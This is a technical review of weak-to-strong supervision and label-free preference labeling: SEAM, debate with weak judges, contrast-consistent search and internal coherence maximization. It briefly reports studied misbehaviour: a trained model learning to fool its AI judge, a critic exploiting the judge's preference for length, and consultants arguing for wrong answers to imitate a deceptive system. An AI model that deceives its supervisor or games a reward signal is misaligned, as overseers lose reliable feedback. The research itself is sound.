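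The way the preference pairs were turned into yes-or-no items may be part of the problem. For multiple-choice questions, Lang and colleagues made a separate item from each question and candidate answer, labeled 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. They do not separately describe how they converted preference pairs. If they used the same method, the supervisor was given only one answer and had to predict whether people preferred it to the other.

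Judging whether people preferred an answer is much harder without seeing the alternative. Suppose people always choose the better of two answers, and that quality varies in the same way for every prompt. A perfect judge who sees both answers is always right. A perfect judge who sees only one has to guess that people preferred it if it is better than the median. This judge is right only 75% of the time, because the preferred answer is below the median when both answers are, which happens a quarter of the time. By the same reasoning, a judge that ranks 70% of pairs correctly, with its errors spread evenly, would classify 60% of single answers correctly.

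In reward modeling, only the difference between two answers' scores matters, so whatever the prompt contributes to both scores cancels, which doesn't happen with single items. Still, this calculation would predict a ceiling near 60%, and the actual ceiling was 50.8%, so the format is probably not the whole explanation.

### SEAM: a written rationale instead of a debate

*Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAM, a method in which the strong model writes a rationale and the weak model picks the label, with both answers in view. The strong model was the base model Qwen2-7B, and the weak one was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model already trained as an assistant.

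SEAM starts from a list of 11 principles, such as "informative", "logical" and "privacy protection", each with a worked example. For each preference pair, it proceeds as follows:

1. The strong model selects the principle to which it gives the highest probability, and compares the two answers in light of it.
2. The algorithm measures how decided the strong model is after this comparison. If p is the probability it now gives to answer 1, the score is 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). An even split scores 0, a split of 80 to 20 scores 0.28, and 95 to 5 scores 0.71.
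3. The strong model adds another principle and extends the comparison. If the score falls, the algorithm drops that principle and tries a different one. A second failure at the same point ends the search.
4. The weak model reads the longest comparison that raised the score, and chooses an answer.

SEAM then discards the half of the pairs with the lowest average scores and trains the strong model on the rest. The score rises with the strong model's confidence, justified or not, so a rationale that makes the model highly confident in the wrong answer easily passes this filter.

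Li and colleagues tested SEAM on six preference datasets, with debate and consultancy as baselines. The table shows averages over the six. The weak model's own test accuracy was 54.5%, and a strong model trained on gold labels reached 67.8%.

| Source of the labels | Correct labels | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 54.6% | 56.0% | 11% |
| Weak model after a debate | 50.5% | 52.8% | −13% |
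| Weak model after consultancy | 55.9% | 57.7% | 24% |
| Strong model alone | 59.0% | 58.3% | 29% |
| SEAM without filtering | 60.7% | 59.4% | 37% |
| SEAM | 66.3% | 60.1% | 42% |

Reading debates made the weak model's labels much less accurate here. On HelpSteer, a dataset about helpfulness, the model chose correctly on 66.8% of pairs unaided and on 51.2% after reading a debate. This model was much smaller than Lang and colleagues' supervisors, at 1.5 billion parameters, and unlike them it had not been trained on transcripts.

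SEAM's student beat the plain student by 4.1 points on average, but nearly half of that gain comes from a single harmlessness dataset, where accuracy rose from 38.7%, well below chance, to 50.2%, about chance. The ceiling on that dataset was 64.1%. Anthropic's helpfulness pairs are a cleaner case. On those, the weak model scored 61.1%, the plain student 66.6% and SEAM's student 68.6%, and the ceiling was 69.6%. SEAM thus raised accuracy by two points, which increased PGR from 64% to 88%. Anthropic's combined dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness was difficult here too, with a ceiling of only 55.5%.

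Most of SEAM's accuracy before filtering came from the strong model, which by itself labeled 59.0% of the pairs correctly, only 1.7 points less than SEAM. Filtering improved the labels by 5.6 points but the student by only 0.7, perhaps because the remaining pairs were the easy ones.

A peer reviewer asked whether ordinary step-by-step reasoning would work as well as SEAM's search through principles. Li and colleagues replied that three step-by-step prompts gave 55.9% to 57.2% correct labels, against 66.3% for SEAM. That comparison overstates SEAM's advantage, because only SEAM's labels appear to have been filtered. One prompt's figures match the consultancy baseline's on every dataset, which suggests that the prompts' labels were unfiltered. Without its filter, SEAM leads the best prompt by 3.5 points rather than 9.

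The same reviewer's more serious objection was that SEAM always asks the strong model to apply the principles faithfully. Experiments on consultancy usually make the strong model argue for the wrong answer half the time, to imitate a system that tries to deceive its supervisor. SEAM therefore tests whether a cooperative strong model can inform a weak one, but not what happens when the strong model has a reason to mislead.

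Li and colleagues also used the students' choices as preference data for DPO, then had GPT-4 compare each resulting assistant with the assistant before DPO. GPT-4 preferred the assistant trained with SEAM's student on 73.5% of prompts, about the same as for the gold-label student (72.7%) and far above the plain student (32.8%). This is impressive given that SEAM's student was only 60.1% accurate. But all the prompts came from one safety dataset, and when Le and colleagues used SEAM as a baseline, it often lost accuracy on data like its training data.

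### When debate helps a weak judge

The two studies' results on debate conflict, and earlier work gives some reason to expect that. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy and with a judge that answered alone, using nine tasks with two possible answers each and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. Debate compared much less favorably with the unaided judge.

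Debate clearly helped when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as with preference pairs, the benefit was small or absent. GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with debates than alone (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone, and debate did not improve its accuracy even on the tasks with a hidden article. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges are unused to debates, because developers train and test models mostly on direct questions.

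In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works. A proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, decides for itself whether to agree, and a weaker judge rules on the solution. In the consultancy baseline, the judge hears only the proposer.

They measured the judge by macro-F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of solutions marked correct that really are correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge finds. The score for incorrect solutions is calculated the same way. Macro-F1 penalizes indiscriminate approval. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

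The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Task | Debater → judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checks, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
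| Logic | Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when a simpler prompt improved the consultancy baseline, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. Where debate helped, it reduced judges' approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points. This is useful for a reward signal because approving a wrong solution trains the model to produce more like it.

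*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes the split as a capability threshold for the judge. On the programming tasks, the judge that benefited was the one that solved the most problems alone. But the logic judges benefited while solving far fewer of their puzzles, so solve rate alone can't define the threshold. The paper also identifies two narrower conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections. Neither condition held in the two pairs of models that showed no gain. This explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it.

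Two of their transcripts illustrate the second condition. In one, the critic pointed out that the proposer's code accepted impossible inputs, and named a lower bound that the code ignored. The judge derived the bound, traced a small example and rejected the code, which it had approved without the critic. In the other, the critic correctly objected that the code failed when n was zero. The judge (gpt-oss-20B) wrote out a table of checks that included a special case for zero, which the code did not contain, and then approved the code.

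In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so the weak judge added little accuracy over using the critic's verdict directly as the label. Similarly, Qwen2-7B alone came close to unfiltered SEAM. The judge could be useful as a check on a critic that might deceive it, but in these experiments the critic was free to give the verdict it judged correct. Adding rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique helped about as much with less compute.

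Preference pairs seem likely to fail the second condition more often. A judge can trace a program on a particular input to check a claimed bug, but has no comparable way to check an objection that an answer is condescending or too vague. Elasky and colleagues leave such tasks to future work.

Weak models may also be poor stand-ins for people in debate experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates about little-known technologies before human and AI judges. They gave about half of the judges a false belief about the topic beforehand. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it near 50%. Among AI judges without an implanted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Experiments with small AI supervisors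 could therefore understate how much debate would help human labelers, although 57.6% is still modest accuracy.

A judge's verdict can also serve directly as the reward in training, without a separate reward model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on math problems, training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% when the judge saw only its solutions, at 74.7% when a critic could respond to them, and at 77.3% when training used the true answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps with a critic than without one, when the model learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell as training continued.

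In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every case, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. The researchers could see that the judge was going wrong because math has known answers. With preference pairs, a critic that exploited the same bias would just seem persuasive.

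## How can a model label preference data without human labels?

In the SEAM experiments, the strong model alone labeled preference pairs almost as accurately as it did with the weak model's help. The next step is to drop the weak supervisor and train the strong model on its own labels, which is called label-free elicitation. The premise is that a base model has already learned concepts such as truth and helpfulness from pretraining, so further training only has to get the model to use them.

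Without a supervisor or gold labels, a model can judge a label only by how well it fits with the others. Researchers have mainly tested this by checking whether the labels contradict each other and whether the model can predict each label from the rest. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) combines both tests. On a public preference dataset, a model trained on ICM's labels matched the majority human opinion on 68.0% of pairs, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on labels from individual people.

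### Contrast-consistent search

An earlier method relied on logic alone. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for the answers to yes-or-no questions in a model's internal activations. (Collin Burns is the first author of both this paper and OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper.) It has four steps:

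1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one version is true.
2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, to remove the difference that comes only from the last word.
3. Train a probe that converts the activations into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. The probe minimizes [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².
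4. Answer "Yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes indecision, because without it a probe that always output 0.5 would have zero loss. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. A probe for falsehood can achieve the same loss as a probe for truth, so the method sorts questions into two groups but doesn't identify which group is "Yes". In their evaluation, the researchers used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

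CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on gold labels gave 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between them. A cruder method, which splits the questions along the direction in which the paired activations differ most, scored 70.1%. Burns, Ye and colleagues took this as evidence that truth is salient in these models' activations.

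Many features other than truth also pass the tests CCS uses. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, let h be 1 if a question contains the letter z and 0 otherwise. If a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. The probe that training finds depends on which feature stands out most in the activations.

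To test this, the researchers asked a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, about the sentiment of movie reviews, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. In many of the training runs, the probe instead separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character named Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. (As Farquhar and colleagues note, these probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer.)

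CCS removes one irrelevant feature, the difference between "Yes" and "No", but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most salient feature may not be knowledge either. Farquhar and colleagues predicted that more sophisticated methods would have similar problems. A capable model also represents people's beliefs, which can be just as consistent as the facts.

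The same problem arises with preference pairs. The rule "the longer answer is better" always marks one of the statements "A is better" and "B is better" as true and the other as false, so a probe for length would satisfy CCS perfectly.

### Mutual predictability

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, also required that the base model be able to predict each label from all the others. Their method, ICM, labels each item true or false. For preferences, each item contains a user's request, two responses, and the claim that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. The text ends with "I think this Claim is", and the label is the next word, True or False.

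The mutual predictability of a set of labels D is

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other items and their labels),

where xᵢ is an item and yᵢ its label. To compute one term, the algorithm puts the other labeled items into the prompt as examples, adds item i without its label, and reads off the probability that the model gives to yᵢ. The sum is always negative, and it is close to zero when every label is easy to guess from the rest.

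This example uses four requests for help with something dangerous, each with one response that refuses and one that complies. Response A is the refusal in the first two items, and response B is the refusal in the last two. Each item includes the claim that A is more harmless than B, so the correct labels are True, True, False, False. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Labels for the four items | Pattern | Probability of each label given the other three | Mutual predictability |
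|---|---|---|---|
| True, True, False, False | Refusals are more harmless | 0.90 | −0.42 |
| False, False, True, True | Compliance is more harmless | 0.70 | −1.43 |
| True, False, True, False | None | 0.50 | −2.77 |
| True, True, True, True | Always True | 0.95 | −0.21 |

The correct labels do better than the patternless ones because three examples are enough to suggest a rule that predicts the fourth. The reversed labels also follow a rule, and only the wording of the claim distinguishes them from the correct ones. Because the reversed rule conflicts with the ordinary meaning of "harmless", the model would probably be less sure of it.

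The last row is a problem because language models readily continue a pattern. After a run of examples that all end in True, the model will predict True whatever the next item contains. The effect grows with the number of items. If 100 identical labels each have a probability of 0.99, their mutual predictability is −1.0, compared with −22.3 for 100 correct labels with a probability of 0.8 each.

### Logical consistency and the combined score

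To rule out such solutions, ICM also counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ),

where c is 1 if two labels conflict and 0 otherwise. On preference data, each pair of responses appears twice, once with the claim that A is better and once with the claim that B is better. The two labels have to be opposites. (A rule that only prohibited two Trues would let through a labeling in which everything is False.) On math problems, two solutions with different final answers cannot both be correct.

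The combined score is U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D), and Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, which makes the penalty I(D) weak. If the four items above also appear with their responses swapped, there are eight items, and labeling them all True creates four conflicts. The double sum counts each conflict twice, so the penalty is 8. At the same probabilities as before, the all-True labeling still scores higher than the correct one, at about −28.5 compared with −42.1. Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly.

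### The search

Trying every set of labels is impossible, since 1,000 items have 2^1000 possible labelings. ICM instead builds up a set of labels step by step:

1. Choose eight items, label them at random, and repair any contradictions.
2. Draw an item. It may already have a label, which gives the algorithm a chance to correct earlier mistakes. Unlabeled items with a logical link to a labeled one, such as the swapped version of a preference pair, are about 100 times as likely to come up.
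3. Give the item whichever label the model finds more probable in light of all the current labels.
4. Repair any contradictions this creates. For each conflicting pair, try every consistent way of labeling the two items and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Compare the new score with the old one. If it is higher, keep the change. If it is lower by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−d/T), and otherwise undo it.
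6. Lower T and return to step 2.

Step 5 comes from simulated annealing, an optimization method that accepts some bad changes early on so that the search doesn't get stuck. The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls to 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n) at step n, with a minimum of 0.01. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at the first step, 33% at the hundredth and 21% at the thousandth.

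The algorithm repairs contradictions before comparing scores so that it can correct earlier mistakes. Suppose it has wrongly labeled "A is better" as True and now correctly labels "B is better" as True. If it compared scores immediately, the contradiction would count against the new label. Repairing first lets it change the old label instead.

Starting with eight random labels is a compromise between labeling nothing and labeling every item. With no labels, the model has no examples of the task and does little better than guessing. When Wen and colleagues started with random labels for every item, or with the model's unaided guesses, the search often got stuck in a poor solution.

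The search takes a lot of compute because each iteration recomputes the probability of every label in the current set. Wen and colleagues report that it needs two to four iterations per item, so the total compute grows with the square of the number of items. At two iterations per item, labeling 256 items takes about 65,000 passes through the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) cites evidence that reusing the model's predictions as examples for the next round produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

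After the search, the researchers use the labels as ordinary training data, either finetuning the base model on them or putting as many as possible into its prompt as examples.

### Why coherent labels might be correct

The score is computed without the correct labels, so it is not obvious why maximizing it should produce accurate ones. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) argues that the supervision comes from pretraining. It defines the coherence of a set of labels as the log of their joint probability, which is the probability of the first label, times that of the second given the first, and so on. A highly coherent set takes few bits to encode with the pretrained model.

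Learning theory has long favored short descriptions to prevent overfitting. Qiu and colleagues prove that this preference gives the best worst-case accuracy guarantee when the model used to measure description length is as close as possible to the process that generates the true labels. A pretrained language model is a good candidate because it has learned from so much text. Under this theory, self-labeling should work only where the model assigns the highest probability to the true labels.

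The guarantee does not transfer directly to ICM. It covers training with some gold labels as well as unlabeled data, and it uses the joint probability of the labels, while ICM predicts each label from all the others. The second difference matters when labels predict each other. Suppose two labels are each a coin flip on their own, but each predicts the other with 99% probability. Their joint log probability is log 0.5 + log 0.99, or −0.70, while ICM's sum is 2 log 0.99, or −0.02, close to the maximum of 0. Similarly, once both versions of a preference pair have labels, each label makes the other easy to predict, even if both are wrong. Evidence about which response is better has to come from the other pairs.

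### Benchmark results

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3 base models on three public datasets. "Unaided accuracy" is the base model's score with a carefully written prompt but no examples.

| Task | Base model | Training items | Test items | Unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution to a math problem correct? | 8B | 2,560 | 2,971 | 48% |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 70B | 2,560 | 1,000 | 60% |
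| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 70B | 2,048 | 933 | 50% |

In the reported experiments, ICM matched training on gold labels on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA result depended on model size, and ICM fell moderately short of gold labels with the 8-billion-parameter model. ICM also beat the commercial chat versions of the models, which had been trained extensively on human feedback.

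The researchers write that they were initially very skeptical of results so close to those from real labels. They repeated the experiment on a copy of the data without the labels, and one of them independently reproduced the findings with different code and a different base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

However, the TruthfulQA result used some information from the gold labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, who later tried to reproduce ICM, report that its consistency rule for this dataset grouped the answers to each question by whether they were actually true. If the model recognizes one false answer in a group, the rule makes it label the whole group false. Removing the label column would not fix this if the group identifiers stayed in the file. The preference data does not have this problem, because its rule only requires opposite labels for the two versions of a pair.

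Alpaca is the most relevant test for reward modeling.

| Method or source of labels | Accuracy on Alpaca |
|---|---|
| CCS | 53.0% |
| Labels from GPT-4o | 65.2% |
| Labels from one person per pair | 65.5% |
| ICM | 68.0% |

CCS barely beat guessing, even though the researchers again counted whichever assignment of true and false scored higher. ICM gained 18 points over the unaided base model, far more than any method for improving weak labels gained on preference pairs, partly because the base model started at only 50%. The base model may have learned what a helpful answer is but not understood the task.

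ICM's lead over human labels is less impressive than it looks because the test labels are majority votes of four people, while the human training labels come from one person per pair. Suppose each person picks the better response 70% of the time, independently of the others. A vote of four, with ties broken at random, would then be right 78% of the time. A model trained on individual opinions therefore learns from noisier labels than those used to test it. ICM's labels have a different advantage. They come from a base model trained on text by a vast number of people, so they may be closer to a majority view than to any one person's.

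Comparing ICM with a model trained on majority votes for the same pairs would have been more informative. The paper's abstract lists Alpaca among the tasks where ICM matches gold labels, but that claim appears in the detailed findings only for the other two tasks. Treating the single-person labels as the ceiling and the unaided model as the weak supervisor gives a PGR of about 116%, which mostly shows that those labels are not a real ceiling. ICM's 2.5-point lead is also suggestive but not conclusive, because with 933 test pairs each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

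Labels produced without humans did about as well as human labels. A 70-billion-parameter base model seems to have a usable concept of which response is better, at least on Alpaca, although OpenAI suggested that preferences might not be salient to base models.

### A task that people do badly

Label-free methods would be most useful on tasks where people are unreliable. As a test case, Wen and colleagues used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man wrote. Five annotators were right on 60% of a 100-item test sample and 53.8% of the training examples they labeled. ICM reached 80%, the same accuracy as with gold labels.

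Weak-to-strong researchers hope for results like this, since the human labels were close to useless here. ICM's contribution is less certain. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the same task, the base model scored about 75% with no examples, 10 points higher than Wen and colleagues had found, and about 78% with gold examples. By those figures, ICM had a gap of only about 3 points to recover.

### Which parts of the method matter

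Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with equally accurate ones, which they made by flipping some gold labels at random. As examples in the prompt, ICM's labels worked substantially better on all the tasks. This suggests that the results were not just due to pretrained models tolerating noisy labels.

This seems to conflict with the OpenAI experiments, where random mistakes did little harm and systematic ones did a lot. ICM's mistakes are also systematic, but they probably have a different effect because they come from the model's own idea of the task. A weak supervisor's systematic errors teach the student a rule it would not otherwise have used. ICM's errors are ones the same model would tend to make anyway, so the labels still reflect a single concept, while random errors make that concept less clear. If the model's concept is wrong, though, ICM's labels will reinforce it.

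The starting labels did not matter much. On TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter model, starting from random labels gave about the same average accuracy as starting from gold ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Starting with every label wrong caused only a moderate drop, and eight random labels would all be wrong in only about one run in 256. The search can correct early mistakes because it revisits items. The wording of the claims probably helps too. A search that starts with reversed labels could settle on a consistent but reversed rule, but the ordinary meaning of "True" makes the correct rule more likely.

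Removing the consistency rule made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it almost always caused the search to collapse into giving every item the same label. Wen and colleagues nevertheless consider mutual predictability more important, because the best runs without the consistency rule were often as good as those with it. However, in a comment on the online announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who supervised follow-up experiments reported becoming more skeptical that mutual predictability is essential.

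### A preference the model cannot guess

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. They described the task only as judging which poem was better. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM did no better than guessing.

The sun labels could have scored well, since a capable model given enough examples might well infer that the preferred poem always mentions the sun and then predict every remaining label with confidence. But the search is unlikely to reach those labels, because it starts from eight random labels and a description that mentions only quality, and at each step it adds the label the model rates most likely. This leads to labels that fit the model's usual standard for a good poem, which has nothing to do with the sun.

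Real preference data contains both kinds of preference. People broadly agree that a correct, clear and polite answer is better than a wrong or rude one, and base models have been trained on plenty of text that reflects this. A company's policy on medical advice, or one group's taste in formatting, is more like the preference for sun poems, and somebody has to specify it. Experiments are needed to find out which preferences belong to which kind. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei have since used ICM to test whether base models already have concepts of moral judgment, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*.

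ICM replaces the labels but not all human input. People still have to write the task description or a set of principles, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen and colleagues' summary of the work for Anthropic's blog. The paper adds that people need to check whether the model interprets those principles as intended.

A more practical limitation is that the labeled items have to fit into the model's prompt together. For Alpaca's short exchanges, the limit was about 160 examples. Conversations used to train commercial assistants can run to thousands of tokens each, so for that data Wen and colleagues developed a version of ICM that uses finetuning instead of examples in the prompt.

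## Does a label-free reward model match human labels in training an assistant?

Wen and colleagues tested whether ICM's labels lead to a better assistant than human labels do, using Anthropic's Claude models and the preference data behind Anthropic's products. In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, the label-free reward model and its assistant both beat their counterparts trained on human labels. In the revised version, which used a stronger model, the two assistants tied on average even though the label-free reward model was less accurate.

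### The first version: Claude Haiku

In the first version, Wen and colleagues built two reward models from Claude 3 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models. They trained one on ICM's labels and the other on human labels, then used each to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model by reinforcement learning. The label-free reward model was more accurate on RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs that covers chat, safety, math and code. The assistant trained with it won 60% of comparisons with the other assistant, as judged by a third reward model based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

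### Scalable ICM

For the revised version, Wen and colleagues used the finetuning-based variant of ICM, which can handle long conversations. It also labels items in batches instead of one at a time:

1. Have the base model label every item without any examples, and repair contradictions.
2. Split the items at random into several groups, called folds. Keep the two versions of each preference pair in the same fold, since either label would give away the other.
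3. For each fold, finetune a copy of the model on the labels in all the other folds. Have that copy relabel the fold, and repair contradictions again.
4. Combine the new labels, finetune the main model on all of them, and return to step 2 for a set number of rounds.

This approximates mutual predictability, which measures how probable each label is given all the others. Calculating it exactly through finetuning would take one model per item, or 5,000 models for 5,000 items. With ten folds, for example, each round takes ten models, each trained on nine tenths of the labels.

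When labels contradict each other, the algorithm keeps the one the model predicts with the most confidence. For example, if the model gives a 90% probability that "A is better" is true and a 60% probability that "B is better" is true, the algorithm keeps the first label as True and changes the second to False. The original search scores every consistent labeling, which would take too much compute when each score requires finetuning.

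These changes make scalable ICM a rather different method from the original search. It has no overall score to decide whether to keep a change, so it accepts every new label. It also starts from the model's unaided guesses, a starting point that often left the original search stuck. As the pseudocode is written, the copies in the second round start from a model already trained on every label, including those in the fold they are about to relabel, so they might partly repeat those labels from memory. The results on public benchmarks came from the original search, so they are only indirect evidence about scalable ICM.

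### The revised version: less accurate with the stronger model

Wen and colleagues used scalable ICM to train reward models from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the much stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. For comparison, they trained the same models on what they call production-grade human labels. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Base model | ICM, 512 pairs | ICM, 5,000 pairs | ICM on 5,000 pairs, compared with 512 human labels | ICM on 5,000 pairs, compared with 5,000 human labels |
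|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63% | 69% | 15.2% better | Slightly better |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74% | 79% | 6% better | Worse |

The comparison with 512 human labels gives ICM ten times as many pairs, so it doesn't show whose labels are better. It does make sense as a comparison of budgets, because unlabeled pairs are much cheaper than expert labels for difficult tasks.

The figures allow a rough comparison with equal numbers of labels. With Sonnet, the 6% lead implies that the model trained on 512 human labels scored about 73% if the 6% means percentage points, or about 75% if it is relative. ICM scored 74% with 512 pairs, so the two kinds of label were about equally useful. With Haiku, ICM scored 63%, compared with 54% or 60% for human labels by the same calculation. ICM's labels were therefore better than the same number of human labels for Haiku, the weaker model, but its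 advantage with Sonnet came from having more pairs.

With 5,000 human labels, Sonnet's reward model scored higher than the label-free version. Most of the difference came from two difficult test sets, Math-debiased and Chat-hard, the second of which often has a worse answer that looks better. Most of the reward models, including Sonnet's label-free one, scored close to 50% on these sets, but Sonnet's model with 5,000 human labels scored 66%.

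This weakness is more serious than the averages suggest. Reinforcement learning pushes an assistant toward whatever its reward model overrates, and in the Chat-hard pairs the more appealing answer is not the better one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tested which measures of a reward model predict how much people like the assistant trained on it. Accuracy was among the best predictors, and the results suggested that a reward model's worst performance may be more informative than its average.

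Wen and colleagues still expect label-free training to beat human labels once models are superhuman at the task. Moving from Haiku to Sonnet raised ICM's accuracy by 10 points, but ICM went from slightly ahead of 5,000 human labels to behind them, presumably because a stronger model also learns more from human labels. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Sonnet was probably not superhuman at judging difficult math, so the prediction remains untested.

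### The two Sonnet assistants

The researchers trained one assistant against each of the two Sonnet reward models for 250,000 episodes, where an episode is one scored attempt at a task. The tasks were a mix of math, code and instruction following. Both assistants then answered the prompts from RewardBench, and a production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored their answers.

On average, the assistant trained with the label-free reward model scored about the same as the one trained with human labels. The label-free assistant did better on chat and safety, and worse on math and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better on math and code because those tasks have clear right answers. The label-free assistant also learned faster, at 2.5 times the speed on the Chat and Chat-hard prompts.

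The Chat-hard result is odd because the label-free reward model could barely tell good answers from bad ones on the Chat-hard pairs. One possible explanation is that those pairs contain deliberately misleading answers, which an assistant seldom writes on its own. The reward model only has to rank the assistant's actual attempts, which may be much easier. The Opus judge may also overrate the same answers as the label-free reward model, which would inflate the result.

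### Why a tie can hide a worse reward model

Reward models of different accuracy often produce equally good assistants. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on choosing the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives about 25%. It then used 17 of them to train an 8-billion-parameter assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When the reward model shared the assistant's lineage and had trained on similar prompts, models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the test raised the assistant's average on nine benchmarks from 54.1 to around 60.

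The shortfall of Sonnet's label-free reward model could easily disappear in the same way. A tie shows that it was good enough for this training run, which is an achievement for a model trained without human labels, but not that the two reward models are equally good.

A more sensitive test is to have each reward model pick the best of several answers to a prompt, then measure the quality of its picks. Malik and colleagues also did this with 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the quality of the picks and the reward models' accuracy. Wen and colleagues could run the same test on their two Sonnet reward models without training any assistants, and check the chosen answers to math and code problems against known solutions.

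The faster learning doesn't necessarily mean better judgment either. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that speed depends heavily on reward variance, which is how widely the scores differ among the answers an assistant is likely to give to the same prompt. If all of those answers get nearly the same score, the training algorithm has little to go on, even if the ranking is perfect. They prove that the minimum time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows in proportion to

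(reward variance)^(−1/3),

so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles that minimum.

They confirmed this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using an existing reward model to define which answers were truly better. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but gave similar scores to different answers, with a variance of 0.111. It improved the assistant much more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the assistant's own answers correctly but had variances of 0.314 to 0.630. Their advantage was temporary because, with longer training, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and the true quality of the answers could start to fall.

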